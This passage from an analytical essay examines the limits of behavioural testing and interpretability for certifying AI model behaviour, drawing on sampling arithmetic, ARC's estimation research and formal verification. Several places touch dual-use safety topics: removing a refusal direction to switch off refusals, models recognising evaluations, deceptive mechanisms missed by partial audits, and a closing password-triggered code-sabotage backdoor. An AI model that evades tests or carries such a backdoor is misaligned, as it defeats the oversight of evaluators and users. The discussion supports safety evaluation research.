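D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival mechanism that is hardest to tell apart from the real one, where a rival is any mechanism that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, as it is for output tests of the loop and the chain, no number of trials is enough. When α is 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3.

The rule of three is a special case of this arithmetic, which therefore applies to claims about behaviour as well as claims about mechanisms. If the claim is that a model fails less often than some small rate p, and it in fact never fails, the hardest alternative to exclude is a model that fails at exactly rate p. Each test without a failure gives −ln(1 − p), or about p, units of evidence against that alternative, so excluding it takes about 3/p tests.

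Most of the mechanisms that He and colleagues studied are sets of attention heads, the parts that make up each layer's attention term. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. To test whether certain heads carry this answer, a researcher runs the model on a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer is John, and copies the outputs of those heads at the last word into the run on the first sentence. If the model now prefers John, those heads carried the answer. The researcher might claim that this works for more than 90% of sentence pairs.

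How much it costs to establish this depends on how close the true rate is to 90%:

| True success rate | Evidence per trial, D* | Minimum number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |

The margin is one-fifth as wide in the second case, and the claim costs about 29 times as much to establish.

Testing on a batch of 100 prompts can make a false claim look true. If a set of heads has a true success rate of 89.5%, the claim that it succeeds more than 90% of the time is false, but it will still succeed at least 91 times in about 39% of random batches of 100. He and colleagues found a similar error rate in six small language models. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts confirmed it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time. Errors were less common in a larger set of false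 claims that included many further from the threshold, where estimates from 100 prompts confirmed the claim 12% of the time.

The researchers then audited seven models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, recording in advance each claim and how many interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. In 89% of cases the number fell within the range they had predicted. Finding promising sets of heads took eight million further interventions, run on stored activations.

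As with behaviour, showing that something exists takes less work than showing that nothing does. A single good pair of heads shows that some pair is enough, but showing that no pair is enough means excluding every pair, up to 165,600 of them in these models, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The pairs are finite in number and can all be checked, but nobody can check every prompt, so every certificate still concerns a rate over prompts of a certain kind.

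One of the audited claims, suggested by earlier research, is that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. In five models, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify that removing some direction would stop more than 90% of refusals. The models refused 65–91% of 572 harmful requests, and removing such a direction reduced this to at most 1.4%. Adding one made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Counting refusals could not have shown how easily someone with the weights could turn them off.

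### Incomplete explanations and false confidence

Barez and colleagues think the most insidious risk of studying a model's internals is false confidence. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds nothing deceptive, and reports that the model has no mechanism for deception, when there could be one in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers report how much they examined and with what tools, and claim only that they found no such mechanism in the part they examined.

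Some gaps are less obvious. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately without capturing how the model computes them. A feature with an innocent label can still contribute to deception. A circuit that explains the model's behaviour on the test prompts may leave out a backup route that takes over when someone disables the main one. Most circuit methods explain a single token, and behaviour that develops over a long reply remains hard to explain.

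Explanations that look complete can also turn out to be partial. Barez and colleagues describe specialists' attempts to explain toy networks trained to multiply elements of mathematical groups. In 2023 researchers published an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024 others argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found that both accounts were incomplete.

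Different internal methods may also disagree. When Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested without saying so, a probe's results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions. Either at least one method was often wrong, or the two were measuring different things. The researchers had more confidence in cases that both methods flagged, which is sensible but leaves the other cases unresolved.

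Barez and colleagues list verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. But these methods currently cover only part of a model, so they can't confirm that a capability is absent any more than behavioural tests can. Finding nothing with both methods can still be stronger evidence of absence than finding nothing with one, since a mechanism that one misses may show up in the other.

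Barez and colleagues conclude that mechanistic analysis is not sufficient evidence of safety and needs behavioural testing alongside it. This may partly support the argument from weak emergence, since testing seems unavoidable if every finding about internals must be checked against behaviour. But premise 3 and the conclusion are stronger than the claim that testing is necessary. In the regulation audit, the investigator used the features to decide what to ask and the replies to confirm the answer, so neither was enough alone.

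### Predicting untested inputs from a mechanism

Ideally, knowing a mechanism in a network would allow exact predictions, as knowing one cycle of a glider gun does. For network B, a tester who knows how both units work can predict that it will turn 1,000,000 into 1,000,010.

For language models, the known mechanisms support weaker predictions. A certified set of heads carries the answer in more than 90% of sentences of one type, but it may not do so in longer sentences or in another language, and the rest of the network can always interfere. Similarly, according to Barez and colleagues, steering vectors that work on one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and they fail without any error message.

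Mechanisms can also differ between models that behave alike. He et al. studied ten training runs of one small model that differed only in their random seeds. All ten completed the Mary and John sentences with 91–99% accuracy. One attention head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the tenth, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. In one run, accuracy stayed at 94% or more for most of training, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%. A developer who updates a model therefore can't assume that it still uses the same mechanism, even if every test score is unchanged.

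Knowing the mechanism behind a regularity can still help show where the regularity stops, which a record of past behaviour can't. If refusals depend on a direction in the activations, researchers can check whether that direction is active on a new harmful request. A weak reading would be a sign that the model might not refuse, even if the request looked like ones it had always refused. Barez and colleagues point out that attackers with access to the model could use the same knowledge to write requests that avoid the refusal mechanism. That is a real danger, but it also means that knowing the mechanism helps people predict where the behaviour will fail.

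The prediction holds only while the known mechanism decides the outcome. With a glider gun, one can check this by looking for objects in the gliders' path. With a language model, researchers can monitor a few directions among a vast number of activations, and something they aren't monitoring may have more effect on the outcome.

### What evaluators need access to

Running a model can reveal more than its outputs, depending on what an outside evaluator can record or change. Barez and colleagues note that black-box access often includes neither the model's activations nor any way to alter them. An evaluator with only that access can observe whether a model behaves well in a test, but can't suppress its recognition of the test and see how its behaviour changes.

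Besides more access to activations, auditors would benefit from control over the raw prompt and from samples of the training data. The most effective tools in *AuditBench* were black-box, but they required control over the raw prompt to have the model continue plain text, write the user's messages or start from a fixed opening. An ordinary chat service may allow none of these. In the 2025 audit, samples of the training data seem to have mattered a great deal. Developers could offer both without sharing the weights.

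Reading activations may not be enough to identify a mechanism without interventions. In one of He and colleagues' small networks, two units were hidden, so recordings of any length left the mechanism undetermined. Setting one hidden unit once resolved the ambiguity. But their certificates need only a record of whether each intervention succeeded, so a developer could let an evaluator specify which heads or directions to change, run the interventions on its own computers, and return the results. The evaluator would never hold the weights or see the activations, which would reduce the security risk. However, the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the interventions faithfully, and somebody with fuller access would still have to find good candidates for intervention.

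The number of interventions needed to test a claim also affects what an evaluator can do in less than a week. A claim that takes 200 is easy to fit in, but one that takes 300,000 may not be. He and colleagues could usually predict this number from a small pilot study, so an evaluator and a developer could agree in advance which claims to test and how many runs each would get.

So far, the developer often does this work itself. Anthropic's researchers ran the experiments on test recognition in its system cards, and they chose which directions to suppress and how strongly. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, they adjusted the strength by trial and error, aiming for large effects without making the model incoherent. If an outside group could repeat the experiments with different choices, it would show how much the results depend on them. Anthropic recommends making white-box audits a standard part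 of safety evaluations before release.

Companies that build products on these models have even less access to their internals. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code. They concluded that such a firm would benefit from building the developer's structured argument that the model is safe into its own safety argument, but that developers do not currently share these arguments with customers.

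## Estimating and proving behaviour from the weights alone

Probes, circuit tracing and other ways of looking inside a model all involve running it, and according to premise 2 that is unavoidable. But some researchers are developing methods that work from the weights without running the model on sampled inputs. These methods work best on small networks or networks with random weights, but those cases are enough to test the premise.

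### The average output of one unit

Suppose a single unit receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs ReLU(3x + 4y). The inputs are independent, and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What is the unit's average output?

The sum 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. ReLU turns the negative half of the curve into zeros and leaves the positive half alone. If p(z) is the density of the curve, the average output is

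∫₀^∞ z·p(z) dz = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995

Sampling would mean drawing random values of x and y, running the unit on each pair and averaging the results. The variance of the output is 25/2 − 25/(2π), or about 8.52, so the average of N runs has a standard error of √(8.52/N). Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 85,000 runs, and each further decimal place takes 100 times as many. The formula needs only the two weights and the input distribution.

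### Cumulant propagation

A second layer makes this harder. The first unit, a, and another unit, b = ReLU(4x + 3y), now feed into a third unit, c = ReLU(a − b). The averages of a and b are equal, so a − b has mean 0. If a − b also followed a bell curve, the average of c would again be the standard deviation of a − b divided by √(2π).

The standard deviation depends on how a and b are related. Their variances add up to 17.04, which would be the variance of a − b if they were independent. But they have similar weights and the same inputs, so they tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance, 8.05, measures this tendency and reduces the variance of a − b to 17.04 − 2 × 8.05 = 0.94.

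| Method | Average output of c |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, with a and b treated as independent | 1.65 |
| Bell curve, with their covariance included | 0.39 |
| Exact calculation | 0.28 |

The second estimate is still too high because a − b doesn't follow a bell curve. About 45% of the time, a and b are both zero, so their difference is exactly zero.

Cumulant propagation extends this approach to whole networks. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the units and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, and for an exact bell curve they are all zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry them through a network as follows:

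1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that approximates it well, and use the polynomial to estimate the new cumulants. Drop most of those above a chosen order, K.
4. After the last layer, read off the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

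This method goes through the network layer by layer, as a simulation would, but it never computes the state of any unit for a particular input, so it is not a simulation in Bedau's sense.

The method works best in wide layers, where each unit adds up many weakly related terms and the distribution of the sum is close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks as 1/n^K, where n is the width of the network. But a higher K requires more computation. With 256 units there are 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and about 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, though many are duplicates.

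The choice of which terms to drop also matters. The covariance between two different units typically shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single unit does not. More generally, cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once can stay large. When Wu and colleagues removed the parts of their algorithm that handle these cumulants, its error stopped shrinking with width.

### Wide random networks

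Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published their results in May 2026. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention and consist only of the kind of layers in the examples above. The weights were random, as they are before training. They asked what a particular network outputs on average over Gaussian inputs.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get a squared error of about ε². Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total time grows as n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm's time grows as n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers and for high enough accuracy (ε² has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n²). It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect to be able to remove this restriction.

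Since the theorem describes what happens as networks get wider without limit, they also tested ReLU networks of width 256. They compared the estimates with averages over 2^34 runs, or about 17 billion:

| Hidden layers | Best algorithms compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times as efficient |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases more |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

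The advantage was especially large for rare events. In another test, they estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. If the output never exceeded the threshold in that many runs, one could conclude by the rule of three only that the probability is probably below about 1 in 1,900. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, and it did better than every other method they tried down to probabilities nearly a hundred times smaller.

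This disproves one version of premise 2. For these networks, we can learn how often something happens without running them, and with less computation than running them would take. But unlike a language model, these networks have random weights and do nothing useful, and their inputs follow a distribution with a simple formula.

Depth is a problem even for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that ARC's own methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC ran the challenge in 2026 as a public contest to find better algorithms. Contestants could use any method, and in the first main phase, with networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, most of the best methods were variations of sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then changed the networks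 to 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. That seems fixable, unlike the restriction to random weights, which is fundamental to the method.

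### The matching sampling principle

ARC has a much more general conjecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* introduces the idea with an example. Suppose that a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

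10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Finding this by sampling whole outputs would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

The estimate holds only if the conditions are independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A few million runs of each condition on its own would not reveal this dependence, so one has to learn it from the structure of the model and its inputs.

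The principle says that knowledge of this kind is always enough to do at least as well as sampling. It concerns a network M with parameters θ and two inputs: a context c and a random input x. The aim is to estimate the network's average output over x for a given c. For every architecture, according to the principle, there is an estimator G, and for every choice of θ there is an explanation π of the network's structure, at most about as long as θ. Given θ, π, c and a tolerance ε, the estimator meets three requirements:

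- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs.
- It is mechanistic.

In symbols, the second requirement is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has the time of about 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as the average of 10,000 runs.

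The context prevents cheating. Without it, the explanation could just contain the average output for the estimator to copy. Bedau's supercalculator could likewise be given an axiom that states the answer. A short explanation can't list a separate answer for every context, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

The explanation need not be understandable to people. ARC thinks neural networks generally contain structures far too complex for that. It imagines explanations in a formal language, possibly as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable, which an algorithm would use to calculate an estimate. So even if Cheng's argument about human-readable rules is correct, it is not an objection in principle to estimating behaviour this way.

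### What "mechanistic" means

The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, an estimator is mechanistic if its answer follows from the network's structure, without any assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

Suppose an estimator has an explanation suggesting that a network's average output is 0. It then runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^n, because it counts the 100 observed outputs but has no structural reason to change its estimate of 0 for the other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, but the estimator can't give the right answer until it has that explanation.

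With a mechanistic estimator, good behaviour on the tested inputs would add almost no confidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. That confidence would have to come from a reason, found in the weights, for the model to behave well on other inputs. This is an advantage when a model may recognise tests, although it seems perverse to give good test results so little weight.

An estimator can run the network and still be mechanistic. Imagine a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for about 49% of inputs, where a rough calculation suggests 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. But if an explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can get the exact figure by running all 1,024 combinations of those bits. The estimate still depends on the explanation, which establishes that those runs cover every possible input.

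ARC had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with something exact. The squared error from sampling is proportional to 1/N after N runs, so the sum of the errors after one run, two runs, three runs and so on is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC's researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum stays finite. They could then have searched for estimators with this purely mathematical property without defining "mechanistic".

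In December 2026 they reported a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model and verified with the proof checker Lean. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) explain in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that it disproves a version of the conjecture about random functions and makes the main version very likely false. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that estimators do as well as sampling. But part of that principle is still a matter of judgement, so it can't yet be fully proved or disproved.

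### Trained networks

The methods for random networks assume that the distribution of activations is close to a bell curve and that the low-order departures from it matter most. But training can make particular high-order departures important. ARC hopes to handle this by giving the estimator advice about which departures to track and updating that advice at each training step.

Wu and colleagues trained a network with their estimates instead of samples. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and the student's weights soon stopped being random.

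Progress on networks that somebody else has trained is slower. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and a model with 100 billion parameters is about three billion times as large. They also put substantial effort into understanding a 432-parameter network from the collection, but failed.

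The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) acknowledges that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which a network has structure to find, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

The same article explains why the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe one can obfuscate a program so that studying its code teaches one nothing useful about how it works beyond what one can learn by running it. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of them could recover the structure. ARC therefore wants to watch the whole training process and record each structure as it forms. It hopes that finding the explanation would take about as much computation as training the model, roughly doubling the total.

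Ordinary training doesn't deliberately disguise anything, so real models may be much easier to analyse than this worst case. But the argument limits what anyone can promise about weights of unknown origin. It also suggests that developers, who can record training, may be able to learn things that an evaluator with only the finished weights cannot.

Another difficulty is that users' requests don't follow a known formula. Studying the weights can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so somebody has to observe what they ask. ARC accepts this kind of sampling because, in its view, nothing has optimised users' requests the way training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them.

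According to *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), one can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can predict this rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that an explanation of the rate exists, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results of computations. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training the networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

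So premise 2 is true of current language models in the weaker sense that, in practice, people have to run them. Christiano is optimistic that explanations exist in principle, but the evidence for this is mostly an analogy with other fields.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Methods that combine sampling and analysis have made more progress on transformers. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes experiments on models with one, two and four layers. The researchers chose tokens that the model would output with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computation as 65,000 forward passes. Within that limit, ordinary sampling would usually not produce a given target token even once.

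They compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare token more likely, then corrects for that bias. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. Its better version runs the model on random inputs and splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines each first part with each second part. From 10,000 runs, this gives 100 million artificial cases, enough to estimate much smaller probabilities.

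Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This favours running the model, since importance sampling uses the activations least. However, importance sampling can fail completely when suitable inputs are too hard to find. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but one can estimate the probability of that output as 2^−256 by treating the bits as random.

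None of this is estimation from the weights alone, because even activation extrapolation starts from sampled runs. The experiments' inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, so the "English" inputs were jumbles of English words. The experiments also covered only single tokens, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes a long reply. ARC suggests that such behaviour could be defined formally using another model. For instance, a reply would count as buggy code if GPT-4 flags a bug in it. An estimator would then have to analyse both models.

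### Proofs about performance

Unlike an estimate, a proof can't be wrong if its assumptions hold. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that output the largest of a few numbers. The main models had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and took four numbers from 0 to 63 as input.

The obvious way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work multiplies by 64 with each number added to the input. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the model works. Its attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. If one can show from the weights that this effect is strong enough, a single argument can cover many inputs.

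Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy for the same model. A better understanding of the mechanism improved the guarantee. The main obstacle was small errors left over after accounting for the mechanism. If there are 100 of these errors, each of size 0.01, with no pattern to their signs, they will typically add up to about 0.1 because most of them cancel out. But a proof has to cover the worst case, where they all have the same sign and add up to 1.

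For a large network with very many small errors, a proof of this kind might guarantee almost nothing even if the model were nearly perfect. ARC's estimators avoid this problem by treating such errors as independent until there is a reason not to. Their estimates can therefore be much closer to the true value, but they come without a guarantee.

### Formal verification

Formal verification goes further and tries to prove that a network has a certain property for every input in some range. Network B, which is supposed to double a number, is simple enough to verify by hand. Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(10 − x) + 10, and there are three cases:

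| Input | Units above zero | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | second only | x |
| x from 0 to 10 | both | 2x |
| x above 10 | first only | x + 10 |

This proves that B doubles every number from 0 to 10, including the infinitely many fractions that nobody has tested, and that it is wrong for all other numbers. But the number of cases can double with each extra unit, so verification programs try to rule out many cases at once, for example by calculating that a certain unit stays above zero throughout the range.

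In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to verify networks for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units. One type of property they checked was that the network never gives a certain warning when the other aircraft is far away. Later programs have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove something much narrower, such as that no tiny change to one particular picture alters its label. In 2020 other researchers verified the same kind of narrow property, for small changes to given texts, in transformers with up to three layers that judge whether a review is positive.

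Katz's group also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one may be hard. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. If any of them had a fast method that always works, they all would, and most researchers believe that none does.

One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose each variable is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or c". This expression is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise:

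1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

If there are m clauses, another unit can add up their values, subtract m − 1 and apply ReLU. It outputs 1 exactly when every clause is true. Asking whether any input makes this network output 1 is therefore the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. (Katz's proof has an extra step to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. A language model's inputs are separate tokens, so the complication doesn't arise in the same way.)

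Like the theorems about rule 110, this is a result about the worst case, and programs often solve large logic puzzles quickly. A fast verifier has to rely on some property of the particular network that makes it easier to verify than the worst case.

The network's average output over random inputs is the proportion of true-or-false assignments that solve the puzzle. Finding that proportion exactly is at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists, but a rough estimate can be easy. A clause with three different variables is false for one in eight assignments, so treating 100 random clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^100, or about 1 in 630,000. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes more accurate methods for random puzzles of this type, and these roughly match or outperform sampling. For a related problem,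 random permanents of matrices of zeros and ones, its methods still performed much worse than sampling.

Verification also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "The label stays the same" is easy to state exactly, but there is no formula for "the model never helps anyone build a weapon". One could use a second model as the judge, as in the example of buggy code, but a proof would then show only that the second model never flags the first model's output.

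### Averages and irreducible processes

Wu and colleagues conjecture that some mechanistic method can match any procedure for estimating such quantities, provided one also knows how training or some other process selected the parameters. They call this conjecture bold. In their example, it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

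The matching sampling principle is mostly consistent with computational irreducibility, though it seems to contradict it. Suppose there is no random input, so there is only one possible outcome. The variance is then zero, and the principle requires the estimator to give an exact answer. But it also allows the estimator about as much time as one run of the system, so the estimator can simply run the system. The principle therefore doesn't imply that an exact outcome can be found with less work than the process itself.

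Rule 30, one of the elementary cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain, illustrates the difference. If a cell's left neighbour is dead, the cell is alive at the next step when it or its right neighbour is alive now. If the left neighbour is alive, the result is reversed. So changing only the left neighbour always changes the result. Changing one cell in the starting row, and no others, therefore always changes the state of the cell 1,000 places to its right after 1,000 steps.

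If a fair coin toss sets each cell in the starting row, that one distant cell is equally likely to be alive or dead whatever the other cells are. So the cell at step 1,000 is alive with a probability of exactly one half, which we can work out without simulation. Yet nobody knows a formula for the cell's state given a particular starting row, and Wolfram regards rule 30 as a leading example of irreducibility. Knowing this probability therefore doesn't refute Bedau's claim about exact outcomes.

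The conjecture does conflict with Bedau's view that observation is generally the only way to discover laws such as how often random grids in the Game of Life produce a glider. If the conjecture is right, there is a way to deduce that frequency from Conway's rule that is at least as accurate as observation for the same amount of work. Nobody has found one. Wu and colleagues list the average behaviour of cellular automata as one setting where people could investigate the conjecture.

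Recurrent networks are another open case. They apply the same weights repeatedly, using the output of each step as the input to the next, much as a cellular automaton does. Given enough steps, they can carry out any computation. ARC expects them to be much harder to analyse than MLPs, even when the weights are random, because reusing the weights makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. A language model also reuses its weights for every token it writes, which is one reason results for a single pass through a random network may not apply to long replies.

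One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, cause a different problem. One of ARC's ideas is to look for structure by compressing the weights. But a model might apply a one-way function to its own weights and then use the result to determine its behaviour. The structure that matters would be in that result, and the weights could look random.

They also show how an accurate estimate of average behaviour can miss what people most want to know. Suppose a model sabotages code only if the SHA-256 hash of its prompt equals a stored string. An estimator that treats SHA-256 as random will put the frequency of sabotage at about 2^−256, or roughly 10^−77. But if the model's builder made the stored string by hashing a secret ten-token password, the true frequency over all ten-token prompts is at least 1 in 10^50. This error is far too small to matter for an average, but anyone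 who knows the password can trigger the sabotage every time.
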